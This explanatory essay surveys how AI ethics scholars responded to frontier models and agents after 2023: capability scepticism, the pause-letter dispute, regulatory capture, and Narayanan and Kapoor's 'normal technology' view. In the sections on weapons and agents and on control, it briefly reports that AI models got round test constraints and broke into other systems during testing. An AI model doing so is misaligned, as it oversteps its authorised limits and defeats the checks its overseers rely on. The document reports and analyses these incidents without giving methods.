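# How AI ethics scholars responded to AI agents and frontier models after 2023

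## AI ethics research and AI capabilities at the start of 2023

AI ethics, as an academic field, studies the harms that artificial intelligence systems do to people and ways to prevent or repair them. The field in its present form dates from 2018, when its two main conferences began: the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Researchers often abbreviate its concerns as FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Until the end of 2022 they worked mostly on systems that sort, score or recognise people. Chatbots that could write came next, followed by systems that act for their users and do paid work. Scholars known for studying biased classifiers had to decide how to respond to these new systems.

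Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI safety try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, misuse or loss of human control. Many of them worry most about loss of control, including the possibility that it leads to human extinction. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places himself nearer the safety side, called the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguished them a little more sharply, saying that ethics researchers have dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety researchers have tried to anticipate the effects of growing AI capabilities.

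### What the field studied, and with what tools

The best-known object of study is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will re-offend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The company behind it answered that defendants with the same score were equally likely to re-offend, whichever group they belonged to. Both claims could be true. Computer scientists soon proved that when two groups re-offend at different recorded rates, no imperfect score can have equal error rates across the groups and also mean the same chance of re-offending in each. Much early fairness research addresses this conflict.

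Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, sorted the 224 papers from the conference's first four years by topic. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. They placed 17% in a category for long-term impact, but the most common subject in it was trust and disinformation, which is far from what a safety researcher would mean by "long-term impact". Work on accountability consisted largely of auditing tools and industry standards. The papers contained little about regulation or how to enforce it.

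Some insiders thought even this work was too remote from the people it was about. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) reviewed 526 papers from both conferences and found that 61% of the 2018 papers mentioned no effect of any system on particular people or groups. By 2021 the share had fallen to 29%. They objected that researchers in the COMPAS papers adjusted the score to make it fairer without asking why police and courts treat some people as more likely criminals in the first place. They saw "threats from super-intelligence" as another case of ethics drifting into speculation while actual people were being harmed. So a year before the public quarrel with AI safety, a prominent group in the field already held that research should start from the people being harmed, a standard that AI safety work would fail.

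The same group described AI systems as sociotechnical, a word that recurs throughout the later debate. A sociotechnical view treats a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it as one system. For example, when a school uses software to detect plagiarism, whether a pupil is wronged depends on the software's error rate, but also on whether the teacher reads the flagged essay, the school's rules on high scores, and whether the pupil can appeal.

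AI ethics researchers also studied face recognition and the labour behind AI. As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then documented these systems' disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Hanna researches the workers who build the data that AI systems learn from. The Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Hanna, 2023) opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, then covers discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through the software that manages workers.

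Buolamwini's work was an audit, in which an outsider tests a system and compares its errors across groups. Such audits usually come after the system is in use. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every trained model, giving its intended uses, the uses it is unfit for, the data behind it and its performance for different groups of people. They also wanted figures for combinations of groups, citing a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, so the judges saw no discrimination against women or Black people. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. Datasheets provide similar documentation for datasets. The remaining standard method is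 participation, which means involving the people a system affects while there is still time to change it. Birhane and colleagues praised a team that designed an auditing toolkit with community organisers.

These tools work best when somebody knows what the system is for. One of Mitchell and colleagues' two worked examples was a smile detector, whose intended use is easy to describe. The intended use of a model that can draft a contract or a love letter is much harder to write down.

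### Stochastic Parrots and the pause letter

The field's most famous work on large language models is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). A language model is a program that learns to predict words from the words around them. Between 2019 and 2021, the largest grew from hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to 1.6 trillion. The paper asked whether the benefits of this growth justified the harms. It cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person, and noted that the people who suffer first from climate change are the least likely to benefit from English language models. It also argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents groups that already dominate online discussion. GPT-2, for instance, learned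 from pages linked on Reddit, where two thirds of US users were men. Because datasets of this size are too big for anyone to document, the paper proposed that developers collect only as much data as they can document. Its most disputed argument was that a model learns only the form of language and, like a parrot, stitches sequences together "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, the paper argued, and then trust text that nobody is accountable for. As an example, it cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's machine translation turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

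Only some of the criticisms in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" depend on whether language models understand anything. If they do, its argument that researchers were wasting effort on a dead end is much weaker. Its points about costs, undocumented data and missing accountability hold either way. Fortune (2023) reported that the paper contributed to Google's decision to fire Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, though Google described her departure as a resignation. Margaret Mitchell, the other co-lead, is listed as an author under the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell.

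On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has since fallen years behind the frontier. Later that month the press reported on *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They warned that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that humanity risked losing control of its civilisation. Yet many of the measures they wanted alongside the pause, such as audits, liability for harm and marks to distinguish synthetic media from real, could have appeared in a FAccT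 paper. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that the pause would not affect systems already on the market.

The institute cited twelve works to support its claim of profound risks. *Stochastic Parrots* came first because the list was alphabetical.

The open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited *Stochastic Parrots*, but the paper's four authors objected to the letter. Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, quoted Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March all four replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had proposed in 2021, but said these were "overshadowed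 by fearmongering and AI hype", a phrase Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Longer extracts in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* list the harms they thought urgent: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the labs build. They called the race to larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive" and argued that people could decide otherwise.

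Shiri Dori-Hacohen also objected, saying that AI need not reach human level to make existential risks worse. Her AIES paper on present-day AI as a contributor to such risks was on the institute's list too. A researcher who had analysed language models for five or six years told Murray, who was writing for the University of California, that he had not signed because the real danger was a model just good enough for companies to deploy but less reliable than it seemed. Within days, the research institute Data & Society supported the reply in *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023) and asked for regulation grounded in rights instead of promises from industry.

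This exchange mixed two disagreements. The first was a factual one about whether AI was becoming human-competitive. The institute cited a report by OpenAI and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and in March 2023 a sceptic could reasonably ask for more evidence. The second was about who causes harm and who gets to choose. No benchmark result could settle it, because a company can exploit its data workers whether its model is weak or strong.

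The hostility between the AI ethics and AI safety communities became public in the spring of 2023, but it began earlier. Häggström recalls a talk in November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he had discovered that the two communities "despise each other". On 30 May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 signatories of a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). Complaints then surged that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument.

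### From chatbots to agents, 2023 to 2026

The chatbots of early 2023 returned text, and users had to act on it themselves. A chatbot could suggest an itinerary for a weekend in Lisbon, for example. An AI agent plans and carries out steps towards a goal with limited human direction, so it could also compare fares, book the flight, add it to the user's calendar and alert the user if the card failed. Ethics researchers anticipated this development early, and Chan and colleagues presented *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* at FAccT in June 2023.

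Developers first gave chatbots tools such as web search. From late 2024 they sold models that reason at length before answering, and in 2025 they released agents that work for long stretches in web browsers and on software projects. By December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Progress on other paid work has been just as fast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

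The models have gone further in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Many readers learned the news from Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The facts at issue in the 2023 dispute have therefore changed considerably. People can still argue about what a model understands, but it is no longer hype to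 call models "human-competitive" in mathematics and much of software.

The change has affected the field's own methods. Birhane and colleagues read papers by hand for their 2022 survey, with two annotators for nearly every paper. Four years later, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to grade more than 3,500 papers on how much ethics and safety researchers engage with one another.

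Scholars in and around AI ethics have responded to these developments in different ways. Some, notably Emily Bender, still doubt that the systems do what their makers claim, and regard claims that AI is powerful as a problem in themselves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that capabilities are growing fast but argue that societies absorb them slowly. A large group around Google DeepMind asked what an assistant that acts for its user owes to that user and to everyone else, while Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Others adopted the word "safety" but insisted that it applies to the whole sociotechnical system, because a model alone cannot be safe or unsafe. These scholars disagree about who is responsible when an agent causes harm, whether AI is displacing creative and knowledge workers, and how much it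 can persuade people and what would make that wrong. They also disagree about what tests of frontier models should measure, who should run them, and whether ethics and safety researchers need to be opponents. Several have changed their minds on that last question.

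## Scholars who still doubt what the systems can do

Capability sceptics think that AI systems do much less than their makers claim. The best known are Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Alex Hanna, a sociologist and DAIR's director of research; and Timnit Gebru. Bender and Hanna host the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, argues that existing tools could do much of what companies promise from ever larger models. They are as impatient with fear of AI as with enthusiasm for it. In the spring of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI as an existential threat, and the speakers included a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) treated the event as part of the senator's "descent into doomerism".

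People tend to accept or reject this position whole, but it contains four claims that need different evidence:

- AI systems are unreliable.
- The words "artificial intelligence" name no coherent technology.
- Talk of superintelligence is marketing, and it helps companies escape laws that already apply to them.
- Nobody can consistently call the technology harmful and still defend "responsible use" of it.

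A language model's proof of a theorem is evidence about reliability, but not about whether the company that built the model is evading the law.

### Harm from systems that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful statement of the reliability claim, and it predates ChatGPT. It begins with people hurt by faulty software. Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him only two years later. In New York, the transit authority tested face recognition and continued the program despite a reported error rate of 100%.

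Both critics and sellers of AI usually talk as if AI products work. Raji and colleagues called this the functionality assumption and found it in their own field. Fairness researchers look for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the systems have some accuracy. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can pick good employees. Some critics even rely on sellers' claims. Opponents of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica warned that it could steer voters with personality profiles, although its profiles were barely better than chance. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype".

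According to this argument, a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and should not be on sale. A regulator who takes the benefits for granted never considers this. She asks whether the errors fall evenly across groups, or whether the people affected can get an explanation, and she treats each false accusation as a harm to be weighed against the system's benefits.

A British case shows how this happens. In 2014 the BBC exposed cheating in the English tests that foreign students took for their visas. The testing company, ETS, then used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to sit the exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check these results but started cancelling visas without asking an expert. Later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. About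 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won. A fairness auditor might have checked whether the software flagged speakers of some languages more than others, but somebody first needed to check whether it could tell cheats from honest students.

Raji and colleagues collected 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted them by cause. Some developers had attempted the impossible, such as reading criminality from a face or predicting crime without accurate records of when and where it happens. Those records do not exist because what gets recorded depends on who reports crimes and where police patrol. Other developers had engineered their systems poorly. Idaho set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose makers had thrown out two thirds of their records as erroneous. Some systems failed only once people used them. A Google search for what to do during a seizure, for example, returned a list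 of things not to do. In the remaining cases, the seller misled the buyer. Amazon said police should set its face recognition product to a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but its promotional material used 80% or 85%. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the product's default setting had falsely matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots.

Once someone shows that a product is broken, the law is easier to apply. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Buyers have an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and people injured by a defective product can sue. Even discrimination cases become easier, because the law requires a tool to predict what its user says it predicts. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find", Raji and colleagues wrote. But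 they acknowledged that, as of 2022, defective software had never led to a product liability verdict, and the Commission could not issue fines under its main power.

Their argument soon reached the AI safety field. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which the British government commissioned after its 2023 summit on AI safety, reprints the table of failures in its chapter on risks. It warns that some faults appear only in real use, so even an informative test of the model cannot establish that the product works. It adds that misleading advertising could become a substantial source of risk.

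Later progress does not change what happened in the 283 cases. The impossible tasks also remain impossible, because even a more capable model cannot find information that its data do not contain. The frontier models of 2026 are harder to fit into the argument. The best agent still falls short of a professional's standard on more than half of freelance projects, so it is right to call it unreliable. But it is also useful, so its failures alone do not settle whether it should be taken off the market. Buyers have to consider each use separately, because someone can lose their home over a bad decision about welfare benefits, whereas a botched logo wastes an afternoon.

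Gebru has another reason to distrust reported progress. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field had become "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers were neglecting documentation and the rule against testing a model on its own training data. This is a serious objection to many benchmarks, because a model that has seen the answers looks more capable than it is. It does not apply to the mathematical proofs of 2026, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Stochastic Parrots* argued that human readers supply the meaning in a model's output, but a proof checker can verify a proof without supplying any meaning.

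### Weapons and agents

By 2026, like-minded critics had added weapons to the present harms that Hanna listed in 2023. Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and "AI war machines". In August, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, discussed military targeting on Democracy Now! She said that the systems feed into one another, causing civilian casualties, and that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without corroborating the evidence.

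Errors accumulate when one system feeds into another. Suppose one program identifies a person from intercepted calls, a second infers where he is, and a third picks the moment to strike. If each is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. An officer shown only the final recommendation can't see this. Better software would reduce the errors, but it might also reduce the checking, since an officer who has seen a hundred correct recommendations has less reason to question the next one. This complaint therefore still applies after considerable technical progress, although how serious it is in any particular war depends on error rates that armies seldom publish.

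The discussion of agents concerned computer security. In September 2026, Khlaaf appeared on Amanpour and Company (2026) to explain what the programme called the OpenAI "Hugging Face" hack. AI companies themselves have said that their models got round test constraints and broke into other systems. The AI safety researcher David Krueger, also on Democracy Now!, said that people should expect this given "how little we understand it and how primitive our techniques are for controlling it".

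Raji and colleagues had called the fear of losing control of an autonomous agent "extremely premature". They argued that people who hold this fear assume the industry can already make its systems carry out any clearly stated goal and only has to choose the right one. This may be a fair criticism of some safety writing, but Krueger agrees with Raji that the engineering is poor, and he fears losing control because developers *cannot* make their systems do as they are told.

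An agent that breaks out of a test has failed as a product, and by the standards of the 2022 taxonomy, its makers left out a safety feature. But the agent also had to be good at breaking into systems. The sceptics' contrast between a system that works too well and one that does not work makes it hard to see that the same event can involve both a fault and an ability. "Extremely premature" was a defensible judgement in 2022 but no longer is, although the break-ins alone are not enough to establish how likely a catastrophe is.

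### One name for many technologies

Bender objects to the term "artificial intelligence" and argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. He and his colleagues needed one name for a mixed set of problems, from programming languages to neural networks, and wanted to distance themselves from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. They also presented the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence as a "conjecture", so they did not have to support it. Governments later cut funding after official reports in the US in 1966 and Britain in 1973 found great enthusiasm but poor results.

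The term "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of faces, generate text and supposedly spot criminals by their looks. Bender argues that grouping these under one name creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly, and leads people to credit each product with the successes of the others. A police force that buys face recognition may trust it more because a different program did well in biology. She offers no better definition because she thinks attempts to define AI fail. They rely either on human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined, or on a vague likeness to people.

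She is largely right about the umbrella term, and her advice to say which technology you mean is useful to anyone who writes a contract or a law. The term can lead buyers to assume that one product works because a different one did. "Medicine" also covers unrelated substances and is still a useful word, but buyers do not usually make that assumption about pills.

But Bender goes further and says that these systems are "all purpose-built". This is true of a chess program or a protein model, but it was already false of frontier models when she published the article in January 2026. She lists translation software and language models as separate technologies, yet one language model can translate, write software and do mathematics. Her account of generality has no clear place for a single trained model that does many tasks without learning like a person. She accepts that one type of algorithm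 can learn different tasks from different data, with each trained system specialised for its own task, and she criticises the hope for a system that learns as flexibly as a person.

Bender could answer that such a model still only produces text, which people then use in many ways. She calls these models "synthetic text extruding machines". This is a defensible description of the mechanism, but little follows from it about what the models can do, since a proof is also text.

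Gebru once told The Markup that if models have certain capabilities, people should describe those capabilities. She objected to calling the models intelligent because the word lets companies give up their responsibility to build safe systems. A sceptic who follows this approach can accept that a model proved a theorem without accepting that it is intelligent or that its maker should be trusted with anything else.

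### The case against "responsible use"

Many people who work with these tools accept that the technology does harm and try to use it carefully. Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney, formerly DAIR's writer-in-residence, call this middle position untenable in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026). They describe six habits of people who hold it. Such people hear criticism of a product as an accusation against themselves, or point to vulnerable people whom the product might help. They accuse critics of hypocrisy for eating meat or flying, and complain that strong language puts others off. They cite scientific successes that journalists credit to "AI", and they admit that the tools are dangerous for most people but trust themselves to be careful.

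These are mostly observations about how people argue, and a position can be correct even if its defenders are touchy. But there are also substantive arguments. The main one is that the harm comes from the systems, the companies that own them and the governments those companies influence, rather than from the user's personal ethics, so careful prompting cannot remove it. A teacher who checks every sentence a chatbot produces has done nothing about the data centre or the workers who labelled the data. This argument holds however well the chatbot works. The teacher could reply that one subscription makes no difference to the data centre. Bender and Muldowney answer that pointing to other people's compromises leads people to do nothing.

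Their answer about scientific successes depends more on what the systems can do. They say that people who cite these successes confuse different technologies and usually rely on media hype. This works against someone who defends chatbots by citing protein prediction, but not against someone who cites the proofs of 2026, which came from the same kind of model that people use to write emails. They also ask careful users how anyone can know that careful use is safe. Users can now answer this in mathematics and parts of software, where a machine can check the result. No such check exists for a summary of a medical record, or for whether the user is losing a skill.

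They recommend that people stop treating "AI" as one thing. Their example is optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into searchable text. Reporters used it long before chatbots, and Muldowney considers it invaluable. A chatbot can approximate the same task, but they think that does not justify using chatbots in research or journalism. They tell readers to ask what need a tool meets, what evidence there is that it works, and whether the result outweighs the ethical problems.

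Yet a thoughtful defender of responsible use would ask the same questions, and might reject a chatbot for interviews but accept one for finding errors in code. So Bender and Muldowney have not shown that the middle position is incoherent. They have given a strong reason to judge tools one at a time, and a separate political reason to refuse products from companies they regard as bad actors. People who reject their view of the companies can still accept the first reason.

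These scholars also object to the money, electricity and data behind the systems, and Gebru has said the most about this. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) she repeated the criticism of web text in *Stochastic Parrots*, and said that even Wikipedia is overwhelmingly Western and male. A more capable model does not correct this by itself, since it can reason well from unbalanced data. She also told Satyanarayana that computer science used to reward people for doing more with less, while companies now plan as if data and chips were unlimited. Her counterexample is Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools to revive a language and set up its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. Its work shows that some communities can get what they need without the very large companies that produced the record-breaking results of 2026, though one example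 cannot show that small systems would be enough for everything.

### Superintelligence and existing law

In late September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. On 29 September, President Trump and leading technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award, responded two days later. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) quotes her as saying that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". In her view, they wanted to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it.

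The capture is supposed to start when a company says that its product is too powerful for ordinary law to deal with. Governments then look for new rules, and they ask the company to help write them because the subject seems so technical. Meanwhile nobody asks whether the seller described the product honestly, whether it works, and who pays when it hurts someone, as they would with a car or a drug. Bender made a similar complaint in May, when she told the BBC about a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), these claims draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found little sign of that effect on the public in a 2025 survey experiment.

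In November, Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the latest warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings and to the defence contracts the companies want. She also recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change, he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

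The companies' financial interests are real and justify extra scrutiny of their claims, but they do not make those claims false. Krueger gives the same warning as a criticism of the companies, saying that nobody knows how to build the technology safely. The financial explanation also explains little, because it fits opposite outcomes. Gebru says that the companies stepped up the rhetoric because of their share offerings, but also that they are using it as an excuse not to hold those offerings. By her own account, Musk was voicing the fear in 2015, long before there were any such offerings to promote.

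When journalists ask how she knows that "magical machine gods" do not exist, she replies that they are asking the wrong person, because the burden of proof is on those who announce a superintelligence. That is reasonable, and proofs of famous theorems do not show that a machine is all-knowing. But the companies have now substantiated some of their claims about how powerful their systems are, so sceptics have to say which claims they reject.

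The argument is stronger on law than on ability. Voluntary standards are self-regulation by definition, so the White House agreement is the kind of outcome that Gebru warned about. Such an agreement cannot repeal consumer law, though it can give officials a reason to wait. Existing law applies to the companies whether or not their claims are true. If a firm sells an unreliable product as superintelligent, it risks a deception case. If the product is powerful and its maker has said publicly that it breaks into other people's systems, the maker will struggle to argue that the next break-in was unforeseeable. Raji and colleagues noted that the Federal Trade Commission can treat harm that a company should have foreseen as an unfair practice, even when an outsider helped to cause it.

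## Narayanan and Kapoor on fast capabilities and slow social change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also became known for exposing products that do not work. Their 2024 bestseller *AI Snake Oil* defined AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". Watters (2026) later quoted this line back at them in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. Like Bender, they complained that "AI" covers a vast array of technologies. But they wanted readers to learn which ones work, and the book's subtitle refers to what AI can do as well as what it can't.

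They then changed their emphasis in stages, documenting the changes as they went. In April 2025 they published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. In September they renamed their newsletter from AI Snake Oil to AI as Normal Technology. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, announced a non-profit called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still doubt that society will change as fast.

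### Four stages, four speeds

The 2025 essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of imminent superintelligence. By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor meant that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will take decades to transform the economy. They still thought it important, and compared it with electricity and the internet. They accepted that capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, but denied that capabilities determine how fast the economy changes.

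Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives an example. The next version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

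Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matched each stage to a different measure: methods to benchmarks, products to trials of whether they help professionals, early adoption to surveys, and adaptation to economic statistics. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but a lawyer's work is different from answering exam questions. Each stage also has its own obstacles. Researchers concentrate on popular ideas, products are less reliable than the best demonstrations of the model, and users need time to learn. Organisations may have to change how they work, or wait for a change in the law.

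The essay's main historical example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They could learn to do this only by experiment, industry by industry.

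Generative AI seemed to be spreading faster than personal computers had. About 40% of US adults had taken it up within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20% after three. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account and that these figures didn't measure how much people used the technology. According to the estimate in Narayanan's slides, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These numbers are old, but the distinction between having tried a tool and relying on it still matters.

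AI spreads even more slowly to uses where errors can cause harm or lose money. AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on public roads at large scale. Booking travel is less dangerous, but mistakes still cost money, so letting an agent learn from its failures is expensive. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, and privacy rules may stop it from sharing the rest.

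### Control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a capable system becomes dangerous only if it gains power. Many safety researchers doubt that anyone can prevent this, so they work on alignment, which means making sure that even a very powerful system acts as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining power. For example, a company whose invoices are paid by an agent can use measures that work whatever the agent is trying to do, such as setting a spending limit, blocking its access to the payroll system, logging every payment, and allowing a day for someone to reverse each one.

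Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action an AI system takes, because that person soon starts approving actions without scrutiny. Khlaaf described the same problem in military targeting, but Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis. This exclusion limits how reassuring their outlook is.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies have reason to accept such limits because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can deal with the rest. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. But they also give the counterexample of social media companies, which neglected safety and prospered, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Agents could follow either pattern, since a crash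 is obvious but people may not notice when a hiring agent passes over good candidates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also assumed that a system must prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. On this view, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get a more responsible job. Careful organisations buy technology this way, but the assumption does not cover accidents during development. Models have broken into other systems during tests, before any customer could refuse them access.

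Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Resilience means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, a marketer and a phishing scammer can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so restricting the model either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Resilience measures such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whoever wrote the message. Nonproliferation would also leave a few companies supplying everyone, and a flaw in one model could then affect every product that relies on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

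Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that this advice involves a gamble. Early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more expertise in government would help however AI turns out. Open models would help if AI is normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommended promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Software that reaches everyone at once

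Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection that electricity may be a poor guide to software, because a factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, while a company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight. They replied that people who have access to a capability don't necessarily use it, because they still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong.

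Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) returned to the point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published when they renamed their newsletter. They wrote that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor had at first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and in the guide they wrote, "We now realize that we were wrong." In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet. AI comes without that delay, so people must keep deciding whether to use each new capability as it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor still thought this had made diffusion only slightly faster.

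Their own example suggests that the effect can be larger. The guide also reports that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically, so that users no longer had to learn to choose one themselves. A product change like this can remove an obstacle that looked like human habit, although it cannot reorganise a hospital.

The reply also works better for firms than for individuals. A person can grow attached to a chatbot, or have delusions encouraged by it, without any employer having to redesign anything, so some harms can spread as quickly as the software. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that such effects had surprised most observers, and sensibly argued that such surprises make adaptable institutions more important.

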